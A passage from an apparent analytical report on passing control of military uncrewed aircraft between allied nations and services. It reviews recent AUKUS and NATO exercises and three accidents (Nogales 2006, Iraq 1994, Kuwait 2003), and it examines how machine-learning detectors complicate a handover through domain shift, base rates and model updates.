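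At the same exercise, the AUKUS partners and Japan used sound signals to give tasks to an underwater vehicle. This could be another case of one nation directing another's machine, but the Australian department does not say who owned the vehicle or which nation sent the tasks.

### The Australian MQ-28

The most promising aircraft candidate for a transfer of control between nations is the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed combat aircraft that Boeing has been developing for the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF) since the 2010s. The RAAF has received eight, all pre-production models, according to *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots* (Trevithick, 2026).

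Boeing claims that an American or British aircraft could pick up an MQ-28 and use it without running into a difference in standards. *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S* (Trimble, 2026) quotes Glenn Ferguson, who runs the company's MQ-28 programme, as saying "Your CCA is my CCA". He credited a five-year-old agreement between the Australian and American air forces. The U.S. office that manages the CCA programme also gave Australia its government reference architecture.

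Ferguson's evidence is a weapons test on 9 December 2025, in which an MQ-28 fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a flying target. The aircraft used software and hardware that followed the American architecture, A-GRA. This shows that an Australian-owned aircraft can work with American interfaces in a demanding test. It does not show that an American pilot could have taken over the aircraft, because Trimble does not report who commanded it that day. The test may not have included the relevant connection, because A-GRA does not cover the link to a control station and Trimble does not say whether the test did.

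Boeing and the RAAF demonstrated that a crew flying in an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar and command aircraft, could control an MQ-28 drone. Both aircraft belonged to Australian programmes, so the test did not show that one nation could pass control of the drone to another.

The exercise Valiant Shield 2026 brought the MQ-28 together with an American F-15EX fighter and other allied aircraft. Trevithick writes that it is unclear whether any of them sent the MQ-28 direct commands. General Kevin Schneider, who leads the U.S. Air Force in the Pacific, said in July 2026 that most of the interaction had been between test units. The American participants included an experimental squadron that works out how to use CCAs. Schneider said operators from both air forces could next examine "command and control architectures, authorities, exactly how we would use this".

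Schneider's remark is consistent with Ferguson's. Ferguson was describing compatible equipment, and Trimble presents even that as an ability American and Australian pilots "will have". Schneider listed what the two air forces still had to decide before pilots could use it. His list included command-and-control architectures as well as authorities, so the remaining work is more than administrative. Until that work is done, "Your CCA is my CCA" remains a design goal, though some good engineering supports it.

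There are reasons to expect progress. The U.S. Air Force has used at least one MQ-28 in its own work on autonomy, although as far as Trevithick knows the aircraft is not formally part of its CCA programme. Australia has signed an agreement that lets ordinary American squadron pilots fly its F-35s. Lending an aircraft to a pilot before take-off is simpler than handing one over during combat, but the agreement shows that Australia is willing to share.

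The Netherlands has instead joined the American CCA programme. Trevithick reports that the two countries formalised their partnership earlier in 2026. The partnership involves the Dutch in developing the aircraft, and could make later transfers of control easier if both air forces end up with the same equipment. Trevithick does not report any agreement on whether a Dutch pilot may direct an American CCA, or any test of a Dutch pilot doing so.

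### The American services' agreement

Passing a CCA between two American services should be easier than between nations, since both services answer to the same government. Rear Admiral Andrew Loiselle, then the U.S. Navy's director of air warfare, told a conference in April 2023 that he was "very close" to a signed agreement with the Air Force that would let each service control the other's CCAs. DefenseScoop's *Navy seeking ability and permission to take control of Air Force's CCA* distinguishes between the technical means to take control and the right to use them.

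Loiselle said that the Navy had already installed a new control station on three aircraft carriers and would use it for every uncrewed aircraft it bought. The War Zone's *Navy Carrier-Based Drones Will Be Able To Be Controlled* identifies the station as the MD-5, which the Navy also planned to use for its MQ-25 tanker drone. Another admiral, Stephen Tedford, described a further aim of letting fighter pilots take over uncrewed aircraft, which a station on a ship would not by itself make possible. A crewed aircraft would direct an uncrewed one for parts of a mission, leaving it to work out how to do each task. The uncrewed aircraft would then fly back to wherever it was due to land.

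The War Zone gives its own example, involving the B-21, the Air Force's new long-range bomber. A carrier far forward of any land base launches several CCAs, and the bomber's crew takes control of them on the way to the target. After the strike, the crew returns control to the Navy, which lands the CCAs on the carrier. The second handover may be the more delicate, because the carrier receives aircraft that have burned much of their fuel on another service's tasks and must still land them on a moving deck. The Navy would have to tell the bomber's crew beforehand how much fuel it wanted left.

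By July 2026, the agreement existed and included the Marine Corps. Trevithick describes it as a formal agreement to develop common control architectures that will let the services pass CCAs between them in future operations. This is an advance on 2023, when the admiral was still waiting for signatures. But Trevithick does not give the signing date or the terms, and the services have not yet shown the architectures working. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers the "permission" half, such as who decides when the Air Force needs a Navy aircraft more than the Navy does. A joint commander above both services could settle that dispute, but probably not quickly enough for a pilot in combat.

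Publicly known tests, including the Navy's at Gray Flag, have not yet filled this gap. In a modest but useful first demonstration, a Navy crew could launch a CCA, an Air Force crew could give it a task, and the Navy crew could land it.

### Exchanges of AI models and data

AUKUS has gone further in exchanging software than in exchanging aircraft. On 28 April 2023, its three members held a trial at Upavon airfield in southern England in which uncrewed vehicles searched for military targets. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2023), the teams retrained AI models while the aircraft carrying them were in flight, and ran the models on each other's uncrewed aircraft.

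Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* reports that more than 70 people took part, with British Blue Bear Ghost and Australian Insitu CT220 drones in the air. The ground vehicles included Challenger 2 tanks, Warrior armoured vehicles and a hired self-propelled gun. Mixed teams from the three countries developed and tested the recognition models, and updated them to include new targets.

In the three-nation example, B retrained a model for A's aircraft before C's pilot took control. The Upavon trial demonstrated the retraining, and did it faster than in the example, because the model changed after take-off, when it was too late to repeat the earlier tests. It is unclear whether the trial also demonstrated the transfer of control. Breaking Defense reports that the mixed teams operated "different drones", so an Australian may have controlled a British aircraft, but neither account describes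 one crew handing an aircraft over to another.

A later trial took place at Project Convergence, an annual experiment hosted by the United States. Several drones from each nation flew in the same airspace to help a human operator find and attack ground targets, while a joint team retrained the AI and installed it on the aircraft. The UK Government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* (August 2024) claims a seamless exchange of "data and control" between the three nations' technologies. That could mean that a British operator flew an American drone, or that the systems coordinated their movements by exchanging messages while each nation's crew kept control of its own aircraft. The announcement's opening summary mentions only an exchange of data, and the full text does not identify who controlled which drone. The trial is therefore good evidence that the nations shared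 software, but only a possible example of a transfer of control.

The AUKUS partners used the same technology on air, land and sea vehicles at Talisman Sabre in 2025 to detect and delay a mock amphibious landing. Personnel from the partner countries carried out simulated strikes and reconnaissance, directed by a military headquarters. This is closer to a normal coalition, where one headquarters gives tasks to several contingents that each operate their own machines. The partners may have transferred authority without handing over any equipment, but the Australian overview does not specify whose headquarters it was or what powers it had.

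The Army Warfighting Experiment, held on Salisbury Plain in March 2026, focused on sharing data. A shared command hub let the three countries exchange mission and sensor information in near real time while they flew uncrewed aircraft. The Australian department does not mention a change of controller. Commanders need such a hub to see which allied aircraft are nearby and what they are doing, but this view alone does not let them steer those aircraft.

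### Exercises since late 2025

In another Maritime Big Play exercise, which began in late 2025, more than 200 people tested around 30 systems on Australia's east coast. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) describes the series as a way to develop common, open standards. It says that such exercises should eventually let the three AUKUS forces use each other's autonomous systems, but it does not report that they did so in this one.

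Excalibur fired a torpedo in September 2026. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) calls the weapon American, while the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* calls it US-Australian. Either way, a foreign weapon worked on a British vehicle, which is difficult to achieve. It also makes any later transfer more consequential, since whoever controls Excalibur may now control an armed submarine. The ministry's account gives no sign that Britain handed over control during the trial.

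Maritime Big Play Pacific followed off Southern California from 5 to 25 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems* reports live-fire scenarios covering strikes, undersea warfare and resupply under threat. Britain's contribution included thirteen uncrewed surface vehicles and four underwater gliders. A Royal Navy captain said that the partners were "developing the common control solutions" for diverse autonomous systems, so that work was still under way two years after Autonomous Warrior. Control may well have passed between nations during the exercise, but the U.S. Navy did not identify the technologies it was testing, and the British ministry does not describe a transfer. The Excalibur trial of July 2025 therefore appears to be the latest publicly reported candidate for such a transfer.

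NATO's exercises in Latvia instead addressed how to stop large numbers of cheap drones. At Baltic Trust in August 2026, 650 people from 24 nations connected sensors, jammers and command systems. They used SAPIENT, a British-designed common language for such equipment, which had linked more than 70 systems in earlier NATO trials, according to Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems*. If a Latvian radar detects a drone and a Polish crew shoots it down, both systems have to process the same data, but the Polish crew still controls its own weapon.

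The larger NATO event that autumn was Federated Unified Sensing and Effects (FUSE), which combined three activities on digital networks, counter-drone defence and targeting (NATO, 2026). The network experiment was also held in Latvia in 2025, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Improving Interoperability across Domains through Advanced Communications* (2025) called that edition the alliance's largest research and testing event for new defence technologies to date. London Loves Business reports that the 2026 event ended with a scenario of almost 400 drones, including swarms, electronic warfare and cross-border incursions. The drones crossed borders as attackers, and the report does not mention allies passing control of their own drones.

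IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* describes FUSE as an experiment rather than a purchasing programme, involving more than 30 countries and 100 companies. NATO wants national systems to connect through a common architecture without every ally buying the same equipment, and aims to cut the time between information and decision by more than half. NATO says humans would keep the authority to decide on attacks. Because members have their own rules and sensitivities, a faster network does not settle which nation's humans would hold that authority.

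Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, visited FUSE and said he expected units on the eastern flank to have a working sensor-to-weapon chain across several nations' systems "next year". NATO had yet to assess the findings, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*. Such a chain could work with each nation firing only its own weapons. It would involve a transfer of control if a commander from one country could fire another country's interceptor, but the published accounts of FUSE do not report that anyone tried this.

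## What has gone wrong when control was passed or divided?

Public reports of transfers between nations describe no accidents, so the evidence on failure has to come from elsewhere. In 2006, an American border patrol drone crashed in Arizona after its pilot moved control from one console to another. Two older military cases are only analogues, because they involved no handover, but in both, several organisations had divided control of the same airspace. American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, and an American missile battery shot down a British aircraft in 2003. All three cases concern human procedure and conventional automation, not machine learning.

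### The Predator B at Nogales

At about 03:50 on 25 April 2006, a Predator B crashed roughly ten nautical miles north-west of the airport at Nogales, within 100 yards of a house. No one was injured. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the aircraft, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots under contract. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, set out the sequence of events in its *Brief of Accident* (2007). Its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, covers the design of the consoles in more detail.

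The control station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Either console could fly the aircraft, and the same levers did different jobs depending on which one was in control. On the flying console, the condition lever's forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and its middle position cut the fuel off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the middle position locked the iris in place. The camera console's lever therefore usually stood in the middle, a position that would stop the engine if that console took over flying.

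Before take-off, a technician could not establish a link from the first console and, on the manufacturer's advice, swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles. Both then worked. The station's log listed 16 freezes since the previous December, and nobody had found the cause. The NTSB later objected that swapping the cards might move an unresolved fault to the backup console.

Pilots took turns at the controls during the flight. The accident pilot took over for the second time at 03:00, after a briefing he described as normal. Soon after, a screen on the first console went blank and came back with frozen data. He decided to fly from the second console instead, and the agent left the station.

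The checklist for this switch has five items. The pilot turns on the stability system, sets the ignition to "hot", and matches three sets of controls to those on the other console. The checklist also calls for a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back. The pilot said that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. He said he checked the stability system and the ignition, but he did not match the controls. Under CBP's procedures, the technician should have acted as co-pilot for the checklist, but he did not.

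The recordings show how quickly the consequences followed.

| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the position that stops the engine |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on a lower display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft enters a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | The station loses all data from the aircraft |

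The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The upper display on the camera console was not showing engine data, because a camera operator does not need it. The lower display did not rank its warnings by urgency, and the same tone sounded for every fault. The technician heard the tone and thought the satellite link had failed. According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had also frozen, but it had not. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly.

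Instead, the crew cut the data link so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure of climbing and flying a set route until a station regained contact. That would have been reasonable if the console had been the only problem, but the aircraft had no engine power and glided down until terrain blocked the radio signal. It also shut off equipment to save its battery, including the backup satellite link and the transponder that let air traffic controllers track it. A second, mobile control station had been running throughout the flight, but the aircraft was out of reach by the time the crew tried it.

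The lost-link plan was out of date. The pilot who set up the flight had entered an initial altitude of 9,000 feet, although the procedure called for a climb to 15,000. The NTSB explains that pilots had to raise this value as the aircraft left the take-off area, and that a higher one would have given a better chance of regaining contact. The altitude probably matters more for an aircraft whose engine works. Still, the pilot on duty at 03:32 was about to trigger a plan he had not chosen, which shows that inheriting another crew's recovery plan is a practical risk, and one that NATO's handover messages leave open.

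The pilot's training did not prepare him for the switch. He had 519 hours on the Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B, and the older type has no condition lever to match between consoles. His records showed five training events he had not completed, including two called "Handover Procedures", one for the ground and one for the air. Completing them might not have helped, since the NTSB found no specific training on switching consoles in the records. A CBP trainee had approved him verbally, on condition that an instructor was in the control station. That night the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp, and the pilot called him on a mobile phone.

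The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence. It listed the unresolved freezes, the manufacturer's maintenance and CBP's weak oversight as factors. That ruling seems fair but incomplete, because a design that depends on a tired or hurried person remembering one lever will eventually fail with somebody else. It had already failed in July 2004, when the engine of a very similar aircraft, a Coast Guard Altair, shut down after the crew switched operating positions. That crew restarted the engine.

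The Nogales handover was also about as easy as a handover can be. One organisation ran the flight, both consoles were in the same room, and the same pilot was in control before and after, so no authority changed hands. He knew the mission as well as anyone could, but he did not know how the console he was moving to was set. A crew taking over must know how its own station is set at that moment, whereas much of the thinking about handover concerns what the crew must learn about the aircraft. A pilot from another country, using a station that has just been used for something else, faces the same risk and is less likely to recognise it.

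### How often do handovers cause mishaps?

The larger studies do not show how typical the Nogales accident was, because most of their published totals concern human error in general. Adams (2005) reports on a US Air Force study of 221 uncrewed-aircraft accidents in four American services from 1994 to 2003, which identified human factors in 133 of them (60.2%). A 2003 Pentagon study had put human error at only 17%, and other studies put it between 34% and 51%. Some of that spread probably comes from definitions, since counting every accident in which a human factor was present gives a higher total than counting only those that investigators blame mainly on people.

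The Air Force study used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts human causes by level, from an operator's mistake up to supervision and the organisation. *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) applied the same system to 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005, to find out whether the same chains of error recurred. *A Review of US Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accidents* (Kelley, Curry and Feltman, 2020) examined the human role in 288 Army accidents between 2010 and 2015, using the aircraft type, findings and personnel details in each report.

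These samples are large enough for other uses, but their totals combine handover errors with all other human errors. HFACS classifies failures by type, not by when they happened. Nogales would probably be recorded in such a database as a skipped checklist and poor supervision, with nothing to show that it involved a transfer of control.

Classifying mishaps as either human error or equipment failure also obscures the role of handovers. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports that equipment failures still cause most of its uncrewed-aircraft mishaps, although those involving human error have increased significantly. At Nogales, equipment failure led to human error when a frozen console prompted the switch. Crews may often have to pass control when something has already broken.

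Even a reliable count of handover accidents would not be enough to calculate the risk of a handover, because that also requires the number of handovers that went well. On the Nogales flight, pilots changed over at least three times without reported trouble before the switch between consoles that led to the crash. To measure this risk, an armed force would have to log every handover, including those without problems.

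### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were part of a coalition protecting the Kurds and were enforcing a zone closed to Iraqi aircraft. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, examined the Air Force's investigation and corrected parts of it.

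Formal authority was not the problem, because the coalition's air component had the authority to tell everyone in the zone where to fly. It had operational control of the fighters and of the AWACS, a radar aircraft that tracks other aircraft and directs them, and tactical control of the Army's helicopters.

In practice, the air staff did not treat the helicopters as part of its operation. GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident* reprints the opinion of the accident board's president, who wrote that neither the air staff nor the task force above it asked for or received timely details of helicopter flights. Where the daily order listed flight times, the entry for the Black Hawks was "as required." Units also disagreed about how far the airspace rules applied to helicopters. The air component therefore had tactical control of helicopters whose movements it did not know. An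 officer might similarly receive an uncrewed aircraft without knowing which software it runs.

That morning, the F-15s arrived to search the zone before any other aircraft entered, as the rules required. Nobody had told their pilots that two Black Hawk helicopters were already inside. The AWACS crew knew that the helicopters had set off. When the F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts, the crew did not tell them that friendly aircraft were nearby. The helicopter crews could not hear these exchanges because their radios were on a different frequency.

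The fighters then tried to identify the helicopters with IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which one aircraft sends a coded signal and a friendly one answers automatically. The Black Hawks were using a code meant for flights outside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used that code inside the zone and that nobody had ever corrected them. The board's president blamed the mismatch for the fighters getting no answer in that mode. GAO disagreed because, with the settings the lead pilot described for some of his attempts, his F-15 should have displayed a reply whatever the code. The Air Force later analyzed the problem but could not establish why no reply appeared.

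The wrong code was a sign that the two services worked to different procedures, but the evidence does not support treating it as the reason the identification failed. The AWACS was receiving friendly signals from the same helicopters during the final minutes, so a coalition aircraft already had the information that could have saved them.

The lead pilot flew past the Black Hawks, looked at them for three or four seconds, mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters, and shot one down. His wingman shot down the other. The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialed one, the senior director on the AWACS, who was acquitted.

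### The Patriot battery and the Tornado, 2003

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry, which shared information with parallel American investigations.

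Two headquarters divided authority over the battery. An American-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's missile units. Standard doctrine allows this arrangement. That night, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means without the usual links to headquarters, since the crew launched the missile.

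The battery's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other features, including whether they answered an IFF signal. The Tornado was descending towards its base when the computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that label were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry considered that they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

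A reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the classification, but none came. The ground crew had tested the IFF before engine start, but the inquiry concluded that it had a fault that the cockpit instruments did not reveal, most likely in its power supply. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, perhaps because of its poor communications. If the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, it might not have answered in that mode either. The inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor because they made the accident more probable.

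The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. They followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

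This case comes closest to the problem of AI-enabled systems, since software classified an object and people with little time accepted the classification. The software at least used ordinary rules that an engineer could have read and tightened before the war. The crew had difficulty because the rules were chosen for use worldwide and nobody had adapted them to Kuwait.

### Where the failures overlap

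In both shootdowns, some equipment passed a check that did not test the connection between the two sides. The Tornado's IFF worked on the ground, and tests of the lead F-15's system after the 1994 shootdown found no fault that would have stopped it from working. The responses were therefore similar. After the loss of the Black Hawks, the commanders responsible for the operation required spoken confirmation that an aircraft's encrypted IFF had answered before it entered the zone. After the loss of the Tornado, a senior RAF commander recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off.

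The engineering proposal after Nogales applied the same idea to a handover. It would block the transfer if the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. The NTSB could not judge whether this worked, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details it requested. The principle is still sound, and allies could use it when the station belongs to one country and the aircraft to another. But NATO's standard messages allow a module to grant control without such a comparison.

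Comparing settings would not catch a misunderstanding between people. Before firing in 1994, the lead F-15 pilot asked his wingman to confirm the identification, and the wingman replied "Tally two". The lead pilot took this to mean two Iraqi Hinds, but the wingman later stated that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The two pilots were from the same service, flying together and speaking the same language. Controllers on the AWACS shared the assumption that helicopter flights were not really part of the air operation. The planners who set the Tornado's return route used procedures that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles pointed. Agreed phrases would help crews from two countries, but only if each phrase made the speaker state what was confirmed: the aircraft's task, its weapons, or merely that the link was working.

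Responsibility was least clear when somebody needed to intervene. An officer aboard the AWACS, known as the Airborne Command Element, had the power to stop the F-15s. He was following the intercept but did not step in because he did not believe the pilots had committed to an attack, and he was surprised by how fast they moved. The pilots should have reported the unknown aircraft to him but did not. A former air commander later testified that this officer had no decision-making authority at all, while the director of operations said he had personally delegated that authority to him. About a week earlier, when an officer in the same role ordered other F-15 pilots to break off, they at first ignored the order.

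Nogales had a similar gap on a smaller scale. The pilot, the technician and the instructor on the telephone were all trying to solve the problem, but nobody had the specific job of checking the levers. Neither the pilot nor air traffic control declared an emergency. A concept of operations that names who may override whom would address part of this, but it would also need to state who must speak up, because in 1994 the person with the right to intervene was waiting for a clearer sign.

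Shortage of time is the hardest of these failures to assess, because the people involved often had more time than they used. The mission director on the day of the 1994 shootdown said the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone. The Predator was on autopilot, holding its height, speed and heading, when the first console froze. The pilot could probably have spent a few minutes on the checklist, and he lost the aircraft because he hurried. The Patriot crew is the exception, because they believed a missile was about to hit them and could not have known that waiting was safe.

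The practical remedy is to make waiting safe wherever possible, for instance by having an uncrewed aircraft hold its position with its weapons locked until the new controller has confirmed the settings and the task. This would work much better on a patrol or transit flight than when a fighter pilot is taking over the aircraft because an enemy is a few minutes away. Allies who want to pass control in combat would have to do most of that checking before take-off, or accept that the receiving pilot will start with a poor understanding of the aircraft.

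## What does AI add to the risk?

Engineers could read the Patriot battery's rules for recognising a missile, but software that learns from data usually contains no such rules. Programmers write the decision logic of conventional software by hand, whereas AI-enabled systems derive theirs from patterns in training data, according to the American defence department's manual for operational tests of these systems (DoD, 2024). The department adds that the resulting models often depend heavily on operating conditions, in ways that are hard to anticipate.

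A receiving unit can have working controls and still not know what the machine will do. Suppose C's pilot takes over A's aircraft and orders it to search a valley for missile launchers. The aircraft acknowledges the order, turns and begins a sensible search pattern, so every check the pilot can make from the cockpit succeeds. The model on board then scores each object in the camera image, using patterns it learned from B's training images. The display shows an alert for any score above a threshold that somebody chose months earlier. The pilot can see the turn and the alert, but can't tell which features of a lorry raise its score or whether the valley resembles the places where B collected its images.

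Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* describes six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team developed. A controller needs freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. A technical handover mainly supplies the ability to change what the system does. C's pilot may understand the situation better than A's crew did, but has to learn about the system some other way, usually from test results.

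### Test results and the conditions behind them

Engineers can test a conventional machine at selected points and estimate how it will perform between them. If an aircraft is stable at 200 knots and at 300, aerodynamic theory gives them good reason to expect that it is stable at 250. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), points out that machine learning has no underlying theory of this kind, so it is difficult to predict performance between test points or beyond them. A CSIAC (2025) slide on the American guidebook for testing AI-enabled systems reads "Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components or AI enabled systems". A good test score is therefore evidence only that one version of the software did well on objects, places and sensors like those in the test.

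An experiment at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, shows how much a change of conditions can matter. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They scored it on mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a detector identifies vehicles and locates them in the image. The detector scored 86.6 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, but 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles, covering seven of the same types. Foliage lowered the score the most, to 54.1.

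Most of these photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were still plainly visible. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart. Stein and colleagues tested only one kind of detector on a small set of images from the web, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how an operational system would perform from the air. But an enemy can use branches and nets to make the change that caused the drop.

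*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of research on detectors, distinguishes between changes in the image itself (because of fog or a different sensor, for instance), changes in the scene (such as how large and how crowded the objects are), and changes in how common each type of object is. These often occur together. If the aircraft moves from a desert to a wooded region and receives a new radar in the same month, either change or both could cause poor results. Even a new radar of the same general type can affect performance. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists coping with different frequency bands and resolutions among the goals for radar recognition software.

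*SULAND v2* (2026), a paper on detecting landmines from uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles, reports that few studies have tested detectors under changed conditions. A detector that does well on familiar scenes may fail on different soil or in different light, so comparing scores from separate studies does not show which detector would work best in new conditions.

Transfers make such changes more likely. A commander usually passes an aircraft to another unit because it is needed somewhere else, possibly against a different enemy. The owner may have tested the aircraft thoroughly for its own purposes but have no results for the place where the receiving unit wants to use it.

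### The same detector in a different place

Even if a detector's error rates stay the same, its alerts can mean something different to a new unit. In an example with invented figures, a detector finds 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. It examines 20,000 objects near a front line, where 10% are targets, and then 20,000 in a rear area, where 0.5% are.

| | Front line | Rear area |
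|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 2,000 | 100 |
| Targets found | 1,900 | 95 |
| Other objects wrongly flagged | 360 | 398 |
| Total alerts | 2,260 | 493 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 84% | 19% |
| Share of all objects classified correctly | 97.7% | 98.0% |

If a system flags 95% of targets and 2% of other objects, the share of its alerts that are correct is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of objects that are targets. When 2% of objects are targets, about half the alerts are correct. Targets are much rarer in the rear area, so there are about four false alerts there for every correct one.

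DoD calls the share of alerts that are right "precision" and the share of targets found "recall". It requires test plans to include both, along with accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct. In this example, recall is 95% in both places, and accuracy is slightly higher in the rear area, where most alerts are wrong. Precision does show the problem, but a figure from A's tests applies only where targets are about as common as they were in those tests. To restore 84% precision in the rear area, engineers would have to reduce the share of non-targets flagged as targets from 2% to about 0.09%.

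After months near the front line, A's crews would have learned, correctly, that an alert there usually means a real target. If they told C's pilot this before a flight over the rear area, where targets are rarer, they would mislead the pilot. To work out how likely an alert is to be real, C's squadron needs the detector's error rates and an estimate of how common targets are in its own area. A or B can supply the error rates. The estimate has to come from whoever knows the area, which may well be C's own intelligence staff, so the system's owner may not be able to supply everything C needs.

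In a real transfer, the 95% and the 2% would probably change as well, because the rear area would have different vehicles and a different background.

### Models that change after the tests

A test result applies to the version that engineers tested. DoD expects its testers to re-evaluate a system after intentional model updates, after developers add new sensors or data feeds, and as the threat changes. It also expects them to watch for drift, in which the data the system receives gradually diverge from its training data. Their test plans have to record when and how often developers train the models, and which data and model versions each result applies to.

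Retraining is also partly random, so running the same process twice on the same data can produce different models. DoD tells testers to account for this, and asks them to consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model to run on a different platform. If C installed B's model on its own aircraft, it could not assume that A's results still applied.

An update can also improve the average result while making a particular case worse. Stein and colleagues tried to repair their detector by adding photographs that generative AI had edited to show camouflaged vehicles. The best version raised the score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9, still far below 86.6, with no clear loss on uncamouflaged ones. With a different image editor, the overall score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 61.4, but the score on multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised covering that mainly changes a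 vehicle's surface texture, fell from 75.4 to 66.5. The size of that fall is uncertain because only 69 photographs showed this kind of camouflage and results varied between training runs. If an update to A's aircraft had a similar effect, B could truthfully report that the new version handled camouflage better, while C's pilot would be worse off against an enemy using multi-spectral camouflage.

American testers have started to adapt. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers continuous testing, runtime assurance (safeguards that check the software's behaviour during operation) and certification for particular tasks. Task-based certification would suit transfers because a receiving unit could check whether the evidence covers its intended task. The test organisations may not be ready, however. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said that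 it "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. When teams retrain a model during a flight, as the AUKUS partners did at Upavon, only automatic checks are likely to be quick enough.

DoD also wants testers to support ways of returning a system to an earlier version, or to a safer mode, if it performs badly. In a transfer, the person who needs this safeguard may not control it. C's pilot sees the bad performance but has to persuade A to change the software.

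The 2024 manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. DoD planned to add both when test procedures for them had matured. Developers who use reinforcement learning to teach an uncrewed aircraft to manoeuvre would therefore be working outside the manual's procedures, and a receiving nation could not assume that an American system had passed them.

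### Tasks that keep running

In the earlier example of a radar that switches on after waypoint 3, C's pilot inherits an instruction from A's crew, but the instruction has a fixed meaning. A task such as "search this valley for launchers and follow any you find" leaves the onboard software to decide throughout the flight what counts as a launcher and whether to follow it, even after the person who chose the task has given up control.

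Boardman and McNeish discuss control in advance, in which people set limits, permitted actions and conditions for aborting before the system acts. They consider it the only feasible kind of control in some situations, such as when an enemy blocks communications, the system has to react too fast for a person to intervene, or there are too many systems to supervise. It requires somebody to think through what might happen. After a handover, that person is no longer in charge, and the new controller may face a situation that nobody considered.

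Suppose A's crew sets a low threshold for alerts because missing a launcher would be a serious mistake and A has analysts on the ground to check each alert. C's pilot takes over without the analysts and receives many more alerts than one person in a fighter can check. The aircraft may also leave C's formation to follow a lorry. The aircraft is working as A's crew intended, but their choices were made for circumstances that no longer exist.

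C's pilot could avoid this by cancelling every inherited task when taking over. That is a reasonable default for a reconnaissance flight, but it carries some risk in combat, because one of the cancelled instructions may have been keeping the aircraft out of a friendly missile battery's field of fire.

### Trust without shared training

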